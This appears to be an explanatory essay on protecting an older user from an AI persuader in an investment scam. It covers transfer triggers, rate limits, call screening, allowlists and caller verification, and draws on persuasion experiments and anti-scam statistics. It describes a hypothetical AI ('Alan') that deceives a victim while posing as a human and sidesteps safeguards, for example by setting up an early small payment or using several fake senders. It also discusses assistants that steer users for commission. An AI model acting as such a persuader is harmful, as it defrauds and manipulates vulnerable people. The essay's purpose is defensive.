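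DBS plans to ask customers more questions before risky transfers, such as who requested the payment. This may well help someone who is already having doubts. But a reasonable answer shouldn't be grounds for skipping a hold, since a persuader can coach the victim to give one. The bank's records showed the size of the transfers regardless of what the woman said about them.

The contact list has the same weakness, because Ruth decides who is on it. After two weeks of pleasant conversation, she may have saved Alan's number without being asked. A guardian that used the date of first contact, or the time since she saved the number, would be harder to fool.

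Lastly, the trigger should be hard to avoid without giving up the attack. A filter for the word "investment" is easy to avoid, because Alan can call the platform something else. A trigger based on money leaving Ruth's account is much harder to avoid, because the fraud group gets nothing until she pays, whatever story Alan tells.

### When the attacker knows the trigger

Google and the Singapore banks publish the conditions for their triggers, and the banks give exact percentages. One objection is that this tells fraudsters what to avoid, and some triggers are easy to avoid. A caller can ask the victim to save the number under "bank security" before opening the app. Cavaglieri's *The WhatsApp screen-sharing scam that could drain your bank account* describes fraudsters switching to a video call on WhatsApp or FaceTime, where sharing a screen takes a few taps. Google describes its trigger as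 a phone call with an unsaved number, so a call through another app may not set it off.

Other companies have covered part of that gap. WhatsApp now warns people who try to share their screen with an unknown contact. Revolut (2026) added a banner to its app that appears during any call, including calls through other apps, and tells the customer whether the caller is from Revolut. This trigger is much broader than Google's, and will go off when someone checks their balance while chatting to their sister. But a banner is easy to ignore when it doesn't matter. (Android users have to switch it on.)

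Avoiding a trigger in other ways weakens the attack. A fraudster who gives up screen sharing can no longer read one-time passcodes off the victim's phone or check that the victim has typed the right account number, and has to rely on what a frightened person reads out. In CNA's *Banks could hold or stop transfers to fight fraud*, Kelvin Law of Nanyang Business School predicts that people will get around the half-of-balance limit by transferring 49%. A fraudster who does this has to return for the rest and keep the victim from talking to anyone in the meantime.

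Cavaglieri tells of "William", whom two fake inspectors kept on the phone for 20 hours over three days. It ended when his brother and sister-in-law arrived and told him it was a scam. By then he had lost more than £27,000, so making an attack take longer is only a partial defence. Fraudsters also find methods that the trigger doesn't cover. In 2025 some in Singapore began persuading victims to buy and hand over gold bars, which are harder for the authorities to trace. Whoever collects the gold risks arrest, but the victim still loses the money.

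Banks can keep some thresholds secret, as DBS does with the amount above which it demands extra authentication. This may help for a while, but a fraud group can find such a limit by making test payments from its own accounts, or by noticing the amounts at which its victims' payments are held up. A designer should therefore choose triggers that would still be useful if the attacker knew them, and treat secrecy as a bonus.

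Alan could get around a trigger on new recipients by preparing early. In the third week it could suggest that Ruth try the platform with $50, so that by the eleventh week the platform would be an established recipient and she could send it her savings without a wait. Her bank can prevent this by treating a recipient as new until she has sent them a comparable amount.

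## Limiting how fast, how much and how often a persuader can speak

Once a trigger has marked Alan as a recent contact, Ruth's guardian can limit him to, for example, 50 words every two minutes. It can also end each session after, say, 15 minutes, or allow only a few sessions a month. Enforcing these limits takes only a clock and a word counter, so a small model can do it however well Alan writes. But Alan still chooses the words that get through, so the limits are only useful if persuasion depends heavily on volume.

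### Slowing an AI to human speed

Hackenburg and colleagues tested a rate limit in the same experiments in which AI beat the debating champions. In most of their 18,978 conversations, a participant rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A typical conversation took six turns and 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted to an AI about something unrelated to politics.

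The human persuaders had several advantages. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and could win a top prize of £1,000. The "selected laypeople" had come through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and the canvassers worked for a fundraising firm.

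| Human persuaders | Number | Change in attitudes (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(A separate analysis, which compares persuaders only within the same experiment, puts the lead over the uncoached debaters at 6.0 points.)

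For the coaching, debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them. The tool also showed what the AI would have written at any stage of their old conversations. Their improvement of about a point was not statistically significant.

Limiting the AI's speed and message length worked better. Without limits, it wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held some of the AI persuaders to roughly 55 words and 92 seconds per message, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

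The throttle made messages shorter and slower, so the experiment can't show which change mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues think the throttle worked mainly by limiting how many facts the AI could present. The unthrottled AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the throttled AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in their persuasiveness.

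The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and participants were hardly any more likely to suspect lying when more of a persuader's claims were false. A persuader willing to make up claims can't run out of them. A word limit restricts false claims as well as true ones, without anyone having to check which are which.

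### How much persuasion was left

A lead of zero is easy to mistake for an effect of zero. The throttled AI was still about as persuasive as champion debaters who had practised against it. Unthrottled AI had moved attitudes by an average of 13.9 points in the first two experiments, and throttling removed 4.2 of them:

claims removed = (37 − 12) / 37 ≈ 68%

persuasion removed = 4.2 / 13.9 ≈ 30%

Cutting the AI's claims by two-thirds reduced its effect by less than a third. The 12 remaining claims were associated with a change of 9.7 points, or about 0.8 points each, while the other 25 had added less than 0.2 points each.

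A tighter limit might not reduce persuasion much further. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies they made only about three before coaching. They still moved people by 8.3 points in those earlier conversations.

The extreme case is a persuader that can send one message and nothing else. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had some people read a 200-word message by an AI and others talk to it. The conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5. The message alone therefore achieved

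1 / 1.41 ≈ 71% and 1 / 1.52 ≈ 66%

of what the conversation did. A guardian that cut Alan off after one good message could still be too late to prevent two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. The advantage of conversation isn't entirely settled, either. A survey, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes an experiment in which six turns of chat changed policy attitudes no more than a single message.

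A slower exchange also gives the persuader more time to choose its words. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, the researchers had models draft at least 12 replies at every turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for open-source models but only 0.6 for frontier models. Alan could draft thousands of replies in 92 seconds. The rate limit therefore removes Alan's advantage in volume, but Alan can still use its skill on every message.

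The throttle would weaken Alan less than an ordinary chatbot, because Alan is posing as a human and already has to write short messages at a believable speed. In the experiment, throttling lowered participants' ratings of the persuader's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their sense of being understood fell by only 7 points. They also rated the throttled AI 7.5 points more human-like, so a guardian that slows down a chatty AI could make it better at passing for a person.

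Alan needs Ruth to pay as well as to change her opinion of the platform. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation style. The combinations from which people reported learning more also changed attitudes more, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation between reported learning and signing a petition afterwards was −0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero. Limiting the number of facts a persuader can present may therefore do little to prevent a payment.

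Hackenburg and colleagues did measure payments in their last experiment, where participants could donate some of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3 pence per person, and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The experiment didn't throttle the AI, so nobody knows how much of its success depended on speed. The £1 at stake was also far less than $240,000.

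### Ending the session

Shorter sessions may not mean less persuasion, because some evidence suggests that people get better at resisting a dishonest AI as they see more of it. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz with money for correct answers, while a persuader in the chat argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. When it argued for the wrong one, people followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46% of the time and human persuaders 35% of the time.

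Claude's success rate then fell by about one percentage point with each question, while the human persuaders' success rate didn't decline. Most of Claude's decline came from questions where it argued for the wrong answer. People who stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude less on later questions, 60.5% of the time compared with 72.6%.

This helps only when people can catch the persuader in a lie. Quiz takers often can because they already know the answer, but Ruth can't tell whether the platform's accounts are real, and most of what Alan tells her before the eleventh week is true.

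Session limits make more sense against fraudsters who depend on keeping the victim on the phone, as Isay's and William's did. A phone could end any call from a recent contact after half an hour, then block the caller for the rest of the day to stop them ringing back. The victim would then have some time alone to think or ring somebody.

Several American states have chosen a much milder measure: reminders. California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which simulate an ongoing relationship with the user. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default show a notice at least every three hours of continuing conversation. The notice reminds the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

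Other states vary the interval and the audience. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* lists New York and Colorado among the states that require chatbots to remind all users every three hours that they are talking to an AI. Connecticut and Washington require the reminder every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, Oregon's notice also mentions taking a break, but Washington's hourly one doesn't.

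Three hours is very long by the standards of persuasion experiments. Before the first notice appeared, a persuader could hold twelve conversations as long as the 14-minute ones in Hackenburg and colleagues' study.

The evidence that reminders work is indirect. Smartphone users interviewed for *To Stop or Not to Stop* (2026) often named the length of the session so far as their main reason for stopping, but they may have estimated it poorly, which a timer would fix. But *Wearable AR for Restorative Breaks* (2026) compared four ways of getting people to rest during work, and nine of the 16 participants liked a plain reminder least. Some called it monotonous and easy to ignore. The notice also says that the chatbot is an AI, but the labelling experiment described earlier found that this made no difference to persuasion.

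According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the Californian bill would have gone further by reminding all users and making operators take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging people to use them more. The second requirement would have addressed a cause of longer sessions. Without a limit, a persuader can get more time with users by being more personable. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports a field experiment on a commercial AI platform in which giving the assistant a more personal manner increased the number of sessions by about 7% and the total time people spent by about 11%.

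### Contact over several weeks

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of repeated contact with an AI. They adjusted one open-source model's internal activations by set amounts to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed experiences of their own and expressed interest in the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

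Participants found the warm versions of the AI more engaging than the cold ones, but the gap shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 points by the twentieth. They also felt less understood as the weeks went by, yet they grew more attached. Their sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week on a 100-point scale, and faster with the warmer versions. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less.

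A month of warm conversations raised people's interest in future AI companionship by 5.8 points compared with a month of cold ones, but after a single conversation the difference was too small to detect. When the study ended, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and the odds that they did were about twice as high after a month of contact as after one session. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to versions of the AI, but not to one session or a month, so other differences between those two groups could explain some of the gap between them.

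For someone setting limits, the most useful numbers are the small ones:

20 sessions × 5 to 10 minutes = 100 to 200 minutes

That attachment developed in less than three and a half hours of contact. A guardian that allowed Alan ten minutes a day would have permitted the whole experiment. To prevent such attachment, it would also have to limit the number of conversations, perhaps to two or three in the first month, although no study has tested what limit would be enough.

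Kirk and colleagues also tried a seemingly gentler restriction, stopping the model from remembering earlier conversations. Participants noticed, but it made little difference to how attached they became.

An exposure limit is also easier to accept at the beginning. Participants' sadness rose mostly in the final week, when they knew they were about to lose access. If Ruth's guardian lets her get to know Alan for a month and then blocks it, she may be at her most attached and most inclined to look for a way around the block.

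Not every chatbot has this effect. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to a companion chatbot or to word games, and asked them four weeks after the study whether they had kept using the chatbot or playing the games. In the chatbot group 22% had, compared with 62% of the word-game group.

Attachment isn't persuasion, either, and Kirk and colleagues did not try to sell anyone an investment. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the question of whether repeated conversations compound to future research. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) could help answer it. The paper provides a dataset for others to analyse, containing four weekly conversations from each of 770 Italians and a measure of how far each conversation changed their minds. For now, the case for limiting the number of sessions rests on the likelihood that someone who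 would be sad to lose Alan will also be slower to doubt it.

### Enforcing the limits on Ruth's phone

A guardian can enforce any of these limits only if messages pass through it on the way to Ruth. It has to act as a *relay*, receiving what Alan sends, holding it, and showing it to her when the rules allow. Asking the sender to be brief is no substitute, even when the sender is cooperative. Hackenburg and colleagues told their own models to keep to a certain length, and some kept overshooting while others undershot. The researchers had to correct the target every day with the formula

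next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

where E is the average length they wanted, M is the average so far and p is the share of conversations already collected. If they wanted 51 words and the average stood at 60 halfway through, they would ask for (51 − 30) / 0.5 = 42 words from then on. This kept the average right, though any single message could still be long. A relay can simply stop at the fiftieth word.

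Cutting off the end of a long message is safer than summarising it, though cruder and less pleasant to read. To summarise, the guardian would have to judge which parts of Alan's message matter, and Alan could write the message to influence the summary. Ruth would then read Alan's case in the words of the software she trusts to protect her.

*Batching* means saving up messages and delivering them together, for instance at six every evening. It makes a live conversation more like an exchange of letters. The persuader can't follow up as soon as the user hesitates, and the user has a day to talk to someone else before the next batch. Batching doesn't work for urgent messages, such as arranging to meet someone in twenty minutes.

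Daily allowances add up faster than they seem to. The throttled AI in the experiment sent about 6.4 replies of 55 words in each conversation, or roughly 350 words. Suppose the guardian allows Alan only 150 words a day:

150 words × 77 days = 11,550 words

11,550 / 350 = 33 conversations

A daily limit that would irritate most honest correspondents still allows as many words over eleven weeks as 33 of the conversations that each moved people by almost ten points. The effects wouldn't simply add up, but a daily limit clearly also needs a limit on the total, such as 1,000 words until the guardian has confirmed who the sender is.

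Users will also work around limits that get in their way. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) had 24 people write short paragraphs with a chatbot made awkward in six ways. When it gave only one sentence per reply, people sent an average of six prompts, compared with two for an ordinary chatbot. When it hid each reply after 15 seconds, some asked for shorter replies that they could read in time. Another version refused prompts under 20 words, and one participant got past it by adding long strings of repeated letters.

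All six versions made the work slower and harder than an ordinary chatbot, and on average they took longer than writing without AI. With most of them, though, people remembered more of what they had written. The experiment was about writing, so it doesn't show whether this kind of friction weakens persuasion, but it does show that limiting each message won't limit the total if the user wants more and can keep asking. Ruth enjoys talking to Alan, so the guardian would have to count all the messages in a day, including those she asks for.

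These limits also make honest advice less effective. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude raised people's accuracy from 70.2% to 82.4% when it argued for the right answers, and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong ones. A rate limit would restrict both kinds of argument. If Ruth were using a chatbot to understand a diagnosis, a limit of 50 words every two minutes would make the conversation slow and frustrating.

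The guardian should therefore ration only recent contacts, counting from the date of the first message as the previous section suggested, and set no limits on old friends or services Ruth has chosen herself. A slow start does little harm when a stranger wants to discuss gardening. It does more when the stranger is a nurse arranging a home visit, so urgent practical messages need another way through, such as a call from a number the guardian can verify.

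### Several senders

If the limit applies to each sender separately, the fraud group can use more senders. "Alan" could introduce Ruth to "Margaret", who also has money on the platform, and to "David", who helped Margaret set up her account. Each could send Ruth 150 words a day.

Using three agents instead of one may do more than triple the number of words a user reads. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 94 people discuss two social issues with one, three or five AI agents presenting the same arguments. When the agents disagreed with the participant, three agents moved opinions towards their own view by about half a point on a six-point scale, whereas a single agent moved them slightly the other way. Participants felt more pressure to agree with the group, but they didn't find its arguments more convincing.

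The difference between one and three agents appeared on only one of the two issues, and five agents were not reliably more persuasive than one. Some participants facing five agents moved further away from the agents' position. Younger people also tended to be more susceptible to groups than older people, so Ruth may be somewhat less susceptible.

The behaviour of the extra senders also matters. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people discussed their eating habits alongside a second agent that was also a target of persuasion. After friendly small talk, their attitudes changed more when they saw that agent give in than when they saw it resist, but not significantly more than the attitudes of people who had no second agent. A "Margaret" who doubts at first and then agrees might help Alan a little, though the evidence that she would be more effective than having no second agent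 is weak.

A guardian can close the gap by giving all recent contacts one shared allowance. The number of accounts then doesn't affect how much Ruth reads, although three accounts can still pressure her more than one sending the same number of words. But the fraud group can now use up the allowance. If twenty of its accounts write to Ruth every morning, the new clinic's message may not reach her until next week. Dividing the allowance equally between senders doesn't solve this, because the clinic would get one share and the fraud group twenty. The guardian could let Ruth choose which two recent contacts may use the allowance. This would protect the clinic, but by the third week Alan would probably be one of the two.

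## Refusing contact the user did not ask for

Ruth's guardian would have much less contact to ration if most strangers never reached her. Her phone could refuse Alan's first message just by checking whether the sender was in her contacts.

### From strict to loose

| Rule | Who can enforce it | Legitimate contact it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Known contacts only | Phone or messaging app | A hospital ringing from an unfamiliar number, a new employer |
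| Name and reason first | Phone | Callers who hang up on a machine |
| Hold strangers' messages for later | Phone or messaging app | Urgent news, such as a school closing early |
| No adding to groups without consent | Messaging app | Very little, since a real group can send an invitation |

The first rule is an *allowlist*, which blocks contact from anyone not on the user's list. The iPhone comes close with its "Silence" setting, which sends every call from an unsaved number to voicemail. Apple's *Manage unknown callers on iPhone* advises people to save important numbers, such as their doctor's office and their child's school. Tom's Guide's *I haven't answered a scam call in months* points out that this doesn't always work, because some doctors' offices call from changing numbers.

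Only Ruth should be able to add to the list. Alan has plenty of time to keep calling, and according to iPhone Life's *How to Block Unknown Numbers on Your iPhone Automatically*, a stranger who keeps calling may start to get through because Apple's assistant Siri can mistake the number for a friend's.

Asking strangers for a name and a reason loses fewer calls. An iPhone can ask before it rings, then let the user decide whether to answer. Google's Pixel phones also hang up if their software classifies the call as spam. Google's *Screen your calls before you answer them* lists this as automatic on Pixels in the United States, while users in nine other countries have to tap a button for each call. Recent Galaxy phones have a similar feature, but Samsung warns that some callers hang up when the AI answers, and the user may then get no missed-call notification.

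But a stated reason also comes from the persuader. Alan can repeat its story about the county planning office, and Ruth or her phone then has to judge whether the story is true, which again means judging content.

Apple makes a better kind of exception for emergencies. The iPhone stops screening calls for 24 hours after its user calls the emergency services. Ruth's own call triggers the exception, so a stranger can't trigger it with a persuasive story. Less sensibly, neither Apple nor Google screens calls automatically while the phone is roaming.

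Apple (2025) added an optional folder for texts from unknown senders, which stay there until the user marks the sender as known or deletes the conversation. This stops Alan from interrupting Ruth, but its message is just as well written when she opens the folder.

Apple's call settings cover only ordinary calls and FaceTime, so other messaging apps need their own rules. In Singapore, the Police Force's *Code of Practice for Online Messaging and Conferencing Services* (2026) requires the services it covers to get a user's consent before an unknown account can add them to a group. The services must also limit how many new conversations a suspicious account can start, and let users silence, filter or block anyone outside their contacts. They have until 31 January 2027 to comply (Abu Hassan, 2026, *Singapore Enhances Safeguards Against Online Scams, Compliance By End-Jan 2027*).

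Phone networks can block calls too. Singapore subscribers can block calls from overseas, including wanted calls from relatives, and more than 1.1 million have done so, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*.

### How much fraud starts with a stranger's approach

The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) breaks down 16,821 cases from January to June by how scammers first reached their victims. Online platforms of all kinds accounted for 89.0%. By method, messaging platforms accounted for 27.6% of cases, social media for 26.7%, shopping platforms for 11.2% and phone calls for 9.7%. A guardian that screened only phone calls could not have refused the first contact in about nine out of ten cases.

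These shares don't show who made contact first. The shopping-platform share includes people who answered fake listings on Carousell, a local marketplace, although no stranger approached them. The types of scam are a better guide to what refusing contact could prevent.

| Type of scam | Cases | Losses (S$ million) | How it usually begins | Would refusing strangers help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 3,865 | 8.3 | The victim answers a listing | Rarely |
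| Investment | 2,256 | 169.8 | Adverts, searches, online acquaintances, unsolicited messages, group chats | Sometimes |
| Fake officials | 1,363 | 90.8 | An unsolicited call | Usually |
| Social media impersonation | 587 | 3.9 | In two-thirds of cases, a message from a friend's hijacked WhatsApp account | Rarely |

Scams by fake officials are the best reason to refuse calls. They made up only 8% of cases but 22% of the money lost, and about 41% of their victims were 65 or older. Silencing unknown callers is therefore more useful to someone of Ruth's age than it would seem from the 9.7% figure. It has to cover WhatsApp as well, because the police name WhatsApp and phone calls as the usual channels for this scam.

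An allowlist doesn't stop hijacked accounts, because it admits approved accounts and numbers no matter who is using them. If a fraudster takes over Nina's WhatsApp, the messages will come from a contact Ruth has already approved, and only a check on who is sending them could catch the fraud.

### What cold-calling bans have achieved

Apple, Google and Samsung explain how their screening works but give no figures for the fraud it prevents. Governments have measured the effects of banning cold calls, though mostly by counting nuisance calls, many of which come from companies selling real products.

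France used to let companies call anyone who hadn't joined an opt-out list called Bloctel. Only about 9% of French people had joined (CommentCaMarche, *Fin du démarchage téléphonique*, 2026), and consumer groups told the Associated Press that some call centres ignored the list (Corbet, *France is banning unsolicited telemarketing calls starting next week*, 2026). In a 2025 survey, 42% of people said they got at least one unsolicited call a week on their landline (Brosset, *Démarchage téléphonique*).

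On 11 August 2026 France reversed its rule on sales calls. A company may now make one only with the person's prior consent, or about a contract the person already has with it, according to Service Public's *Forbidden telephone canvassing* (2026). The company must prove the consent, and any contract resulting from an illegal call is invalid. Newspaper and magazine subscriptions are exempt.

The early figures are hard to read. Clubic's *Démarchage téléphonique* gives 43,000 reports of sales calls for August and September, and 287,000 for the whole of 2025:

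43,000 / 2 = 21,500 a month

287,000 / 12 ≈ 23,900 a month

That would be a fall of about 10%. But Méchin (2026), in *Pourquoi le démarchage téléphonique continue malgré son interdiction*, gives 16,000 reports in the first month and calls this nearly double the earlier average. The two sources can't be using the same baseline. News coverage of the new law may also prompt people to report calls they would once have ignored, so neither figure shows whether people are getting fewer calls.

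Enforcement is weak. French investigators can't inspect a call centre abroad without help from the authorities there. Clubic calculates that one company fined under an older ban on calls about home energy renovation paid €75 per call, which a single sale could easily cover. A fraud group has even less reason to comply, since it is already committing a crime.

Britain banned cold calls about pensions, but 22% of adults still reported a cold call about pensions or investments in the three months to June 2022, according to the Home Office's *Ban on cold calling for consumer financial services and products* (2023). Some of those calls may have been legal, because the ban didn't cover every investment. The Home Office wanted to extend it to all consumer financial products, but admitted that it didn't know how many cold calls were fraudulent or how much investment fraud a wider ban would prevent.

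The best argument for banning cold calls about investments was that it would help the people who answer them. If no honest firm may make these calls, anyone who does is breaking the law, and Ruth can hang up without listening to the offer. The Home Office recognised that this works only if people know about the ban, but a guardian can know about it on their behalf. Because honest firms obey the ban, strict screening also refuses fewer legitimate calls.

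### The fall on Singapore's regulated platforms

Singapore has figures for fraud itself. In June 2024 it placed anti-scam duties on several large online platforms, and in 2025 the scam cases on them fell by 36.5%, from 31,184 to 19,787, according to *Criminal cybercontent* (2026). Subtracting these from the national totals gives the change everywhere else:

2024: 51,501 − 31,184 = 20,317

2025: 37,308 − 19,787 = 17,521, a fall of about 14%

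The regulated platforms clearly did better than the rest. In a speech to parliament, *Advancing the Whole-of-Society Effort to Fight Scams*, minister of state Goh (2026) says the law contributed to the improvement.

A fall in 2025 shouldn't be credited to any one measure, because the Singapore Police Force's *Code of Practice for Online Communication Services* (2024) required platforms to find and act against suspicious accounts, take reports from users and police, verify accounts and strengthen logins, all at once. The duty to let users refuse strangers came only with the 2026 code, so it can't explain the fall.

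Other defences were changing at the same time. In 2025 Singapore's telecoms companies blocked more than 260 million potential scam calls, the police cut off more than twice as many scam-related phone lines as the year before, and the big banks added friction to large withdrawals.

Some fraudsters may also have switched platforms. Cases on TikTok rose by 37.8% in 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026). *Criminal cybercontent* lists TikTok among the regulated platforms, but the police's annual brief doesn't name it among the companies that took on duties in 2024. The 36.5% figure appears to exclude TikTok, because Meta, Carousell and Telegram alone account for roughly 19,600 of the 19,787 cases.

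### When the user makes the first move

If Ruth's phone refuses Alan's first message, the fraud group can try to get Ruth to contact Alan instead.

In investment scams described by Singapore's police, fraudsters advertise free investment tips under the name of a known institution, such as the National University of Singapore. Anyone interested leaves their contact details or taps through to a phone number. The fraudsters then invite them to a WhatsApp group described as an "investment learning community", where a "mentor" recommends shares and other "members" praise the advice.

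None of the four rules helps much against this. Ruth is expecting the call, so the name and reason the caller gives will match what she was promised. She will look in the folder for the message. She will also accept the invitation to the group, which satisfies the rule on consent. If she rings the number in the advert, an iPhone will stop screening calls from it, because the feature skips numbers the user has recently called. Jane Isay also rang her fraudster herself, after a pop-up gave her the number.

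The French law leaves a similar opening, since people can give their consent on a form. *Fini le démarchage téléphonique* (Journal de l'économie, 2026) reports that some unwanted calls in France go to numbers that people left on sites for competitions, private sales or product tests. An honest company has to say what it wants to sell and how long the consent lasts, up to one year, but a fraudster who has the number can call without doing either.

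A guardian can partly close this gap by ignoring who wrote first. Alan would then count as a recent contact from the day of the first exchange, even if Ruth started it. Strict limits on conversation with recent contacts would be a nuisance, because Ruth has also just written to a plumber and wants an answer. But her bank can still treat a first large payment to either of them as a payment to a stranger.

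Platforms can act earlier, by screening adverts. The Singapore Police Force's *Code of Practice for Social Media Services* (2026) requires platforms to check advertisers' identities against official records, and to carry adverts for financial products only from firms that hold a licence or have a licensed firm's authorisation. Alan can't get a licence by writing better adverts, but might avoid needing one that way, because someone still has to decide whether an advert for a free course on "planning your retirement" is selling a financial product.

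### The assistant Ruth chose

A ban on contact from strangers doesn't protect Ruth if the persuader is her own AI assistant. She installed it, talks to it every day, and may have given it access to her messages. Its operator could be earning a commission on the investments it recommends, and Ruth might not notice that it is steering her, just as most people in the shopping experiment didn't notice.

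The French rules on sales calls suggest a way to limit a persuader the user has invited. Under them, consent covers particular goods or services, expires within a year, can't renew automatically and ends whenever the person says so. A guardian could give Ruth's assistant permission on similar terms. The guardian could also let the assistant answer her but not start conversations, which would stop it from choosing when to approach her. The guardian could easily enforce the expiry date and the ban on starting conversations without reading any messages. Keeping the assistant to certain subjects would be much harder, because the guardian would have to decide whether a chat about her pension had turned into a sales pitch.

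The assistant also shouldn't be able to give other people access to Ruth. Only she should be able to edit her contacts or share her number, because an assistant with those permissions could add Alan to the allowlist or arrange for him to call.

None of this stops the assistant from persuading her in the conversations she starts, which are most of them. But the guardian can refuse to treat whatever the assistant recommends as trusted just because she trusts the assistant. An investment platform she hears about from her assistant is still new to her bank, so her first payment to it should face the same checks as a payment to Alan.

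## Checking who is speaking

Rules about strangers don't help when a fraudster poses as someone Ruth already trusts, such as her bank, the police or Nina. Her guardian then has to check who is really speaking. A weak guardian can do this as well as a strong one if it has better evidence than the conversation itself.

The strictest check is a digital signature. The bank keeps a private key, which is a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Its software uses the private key to calculate a signature for each message, and the guardian runs a calculation of its own:

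verify(message, signature, public key) = valid or invalid

Changing one letter of a digitally signed message makes its signature invalid, and nobody without the private key has a practical way to produce a valid one. An impostor without the key could rewrite the message ten thousand times and it would still fail the check. Calling back works for a similar reason. If a customer hangs up and dials the number printed on her payment card, she reaches her bank however convincing the caller was.

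A face or a voice is weaker proof, because someone has to judge whether it is real, and fakes keep improving. In footage of one faked Zoom meeting, the Singapore Police Force (2026) spotted a distorted background and a partly hidden logo, but warned that real and fake video can be hard to tell apart.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verified financial call | Whether the bank is making a call that displays its number | Callers who display another number |
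| Inbound-only number | That any call displaying it is fake | All other calls |
| Notice in the bank's app | That the bank is calling now | Fake calls, if the customer doesn't notice that the notice is missing |
| Registered sender name | That a text came from the organisation that registered the name | Texts from ordinary numbers, and other messaging apps |
| Reserved government number | That the agency made the call | False officials who call through an app |
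| Passkey | That the user's own device is logging in to the real site | What the user does after logging in |
| Family code word | That the caller knows the word | How the caller learned it |

### Calls from a bank or a relative

Fraudsters can use internet calling systems to display any number, including a bank's. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) announced a check against this, called verified financial calls, starting with Revolut, Itaú and Nubank. When a call appears to come from a participating bank, the phone queries the bank's app, where the customer is already signed in. If the app indicates that the bank isn't calling, the phone hangs up.

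The app can't always give a clear answer. Google's developer page *CallVerificationVerdict* lists "unknown" and a failed check among the possible replies. The announcement describes hanging up when the app confirms that the bank isn't calling, whereas Google's help page *Protect yourself from likely scam calls* describes doing so whenever the bank can't confirm that the call is genuine. The first rule lets a fraudster through if the check fails, and the second may cut off a real fraud alert. The second seems better for banks, because a customer who loses a genuine call can ring the number on the card.

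Banks can also list inbound-only numbers, which they never call from, so that the phone can end any call displaying one without making a query.

Neither check applies to a man who calls from an ordinary mobile and claims to be from the bank's fraud team. According to the Singapore Police Force, the apps of Singapore's major retail banks now show a notice at the start of each genuine call, so a call without one isn't from the bank, whatever number it displays. This is only a partial solution, because the customer has to remember it while a frightening stranger is talking. A guardian can't easily check for the notice on her behalf, because it would have to listen to the call to learn who the man claims to be.

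*How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026) describes a similar check that Google has for relatives. If Ruth and Nina both use Google's phone app, then whenever Nina calls Ruth, her phone also sends Ruth's a silent, encrypted signal. If a call shows Nina's number but arrives without the signal, Ruth's phone contacts Nina's. If Nina's phone replies that it isn't making a call, Ruth sees a warning to hang up, however closely the caller's voice matches Nina's.

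They could still ring from another number and say, in Nina's voice, that she has lost her phone. A family code word is meant for this situation, but anyone who hears it can use it next time, unlike a digital signature, which never reveals the private key. If a false Nina asks, "What was our word again?", Ruth mustn't supply it. Alan also has eleven weeks to coax the word out of Ruth, so even if the caller knows it, she should ring Nina's usual number before sending money.

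### Registered names and reserved numbers

A text message can display the sender's name, such as a bank's, instead of a number. Singapore set up a register of these names in March 2022 and made registration compulsory on 31 January 2023. For about six months after that, texts with unregistered names were to appear under the heading "Likely-SCAM", according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners.

The telecoms regulator IMDA reported that scams by text fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. It later reported a 70% fall in the three months after registration became compulsory. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament that scams that began with a text fell by another 65% from 2024 to 2025, while those that began with a phone call fell by only 19%.

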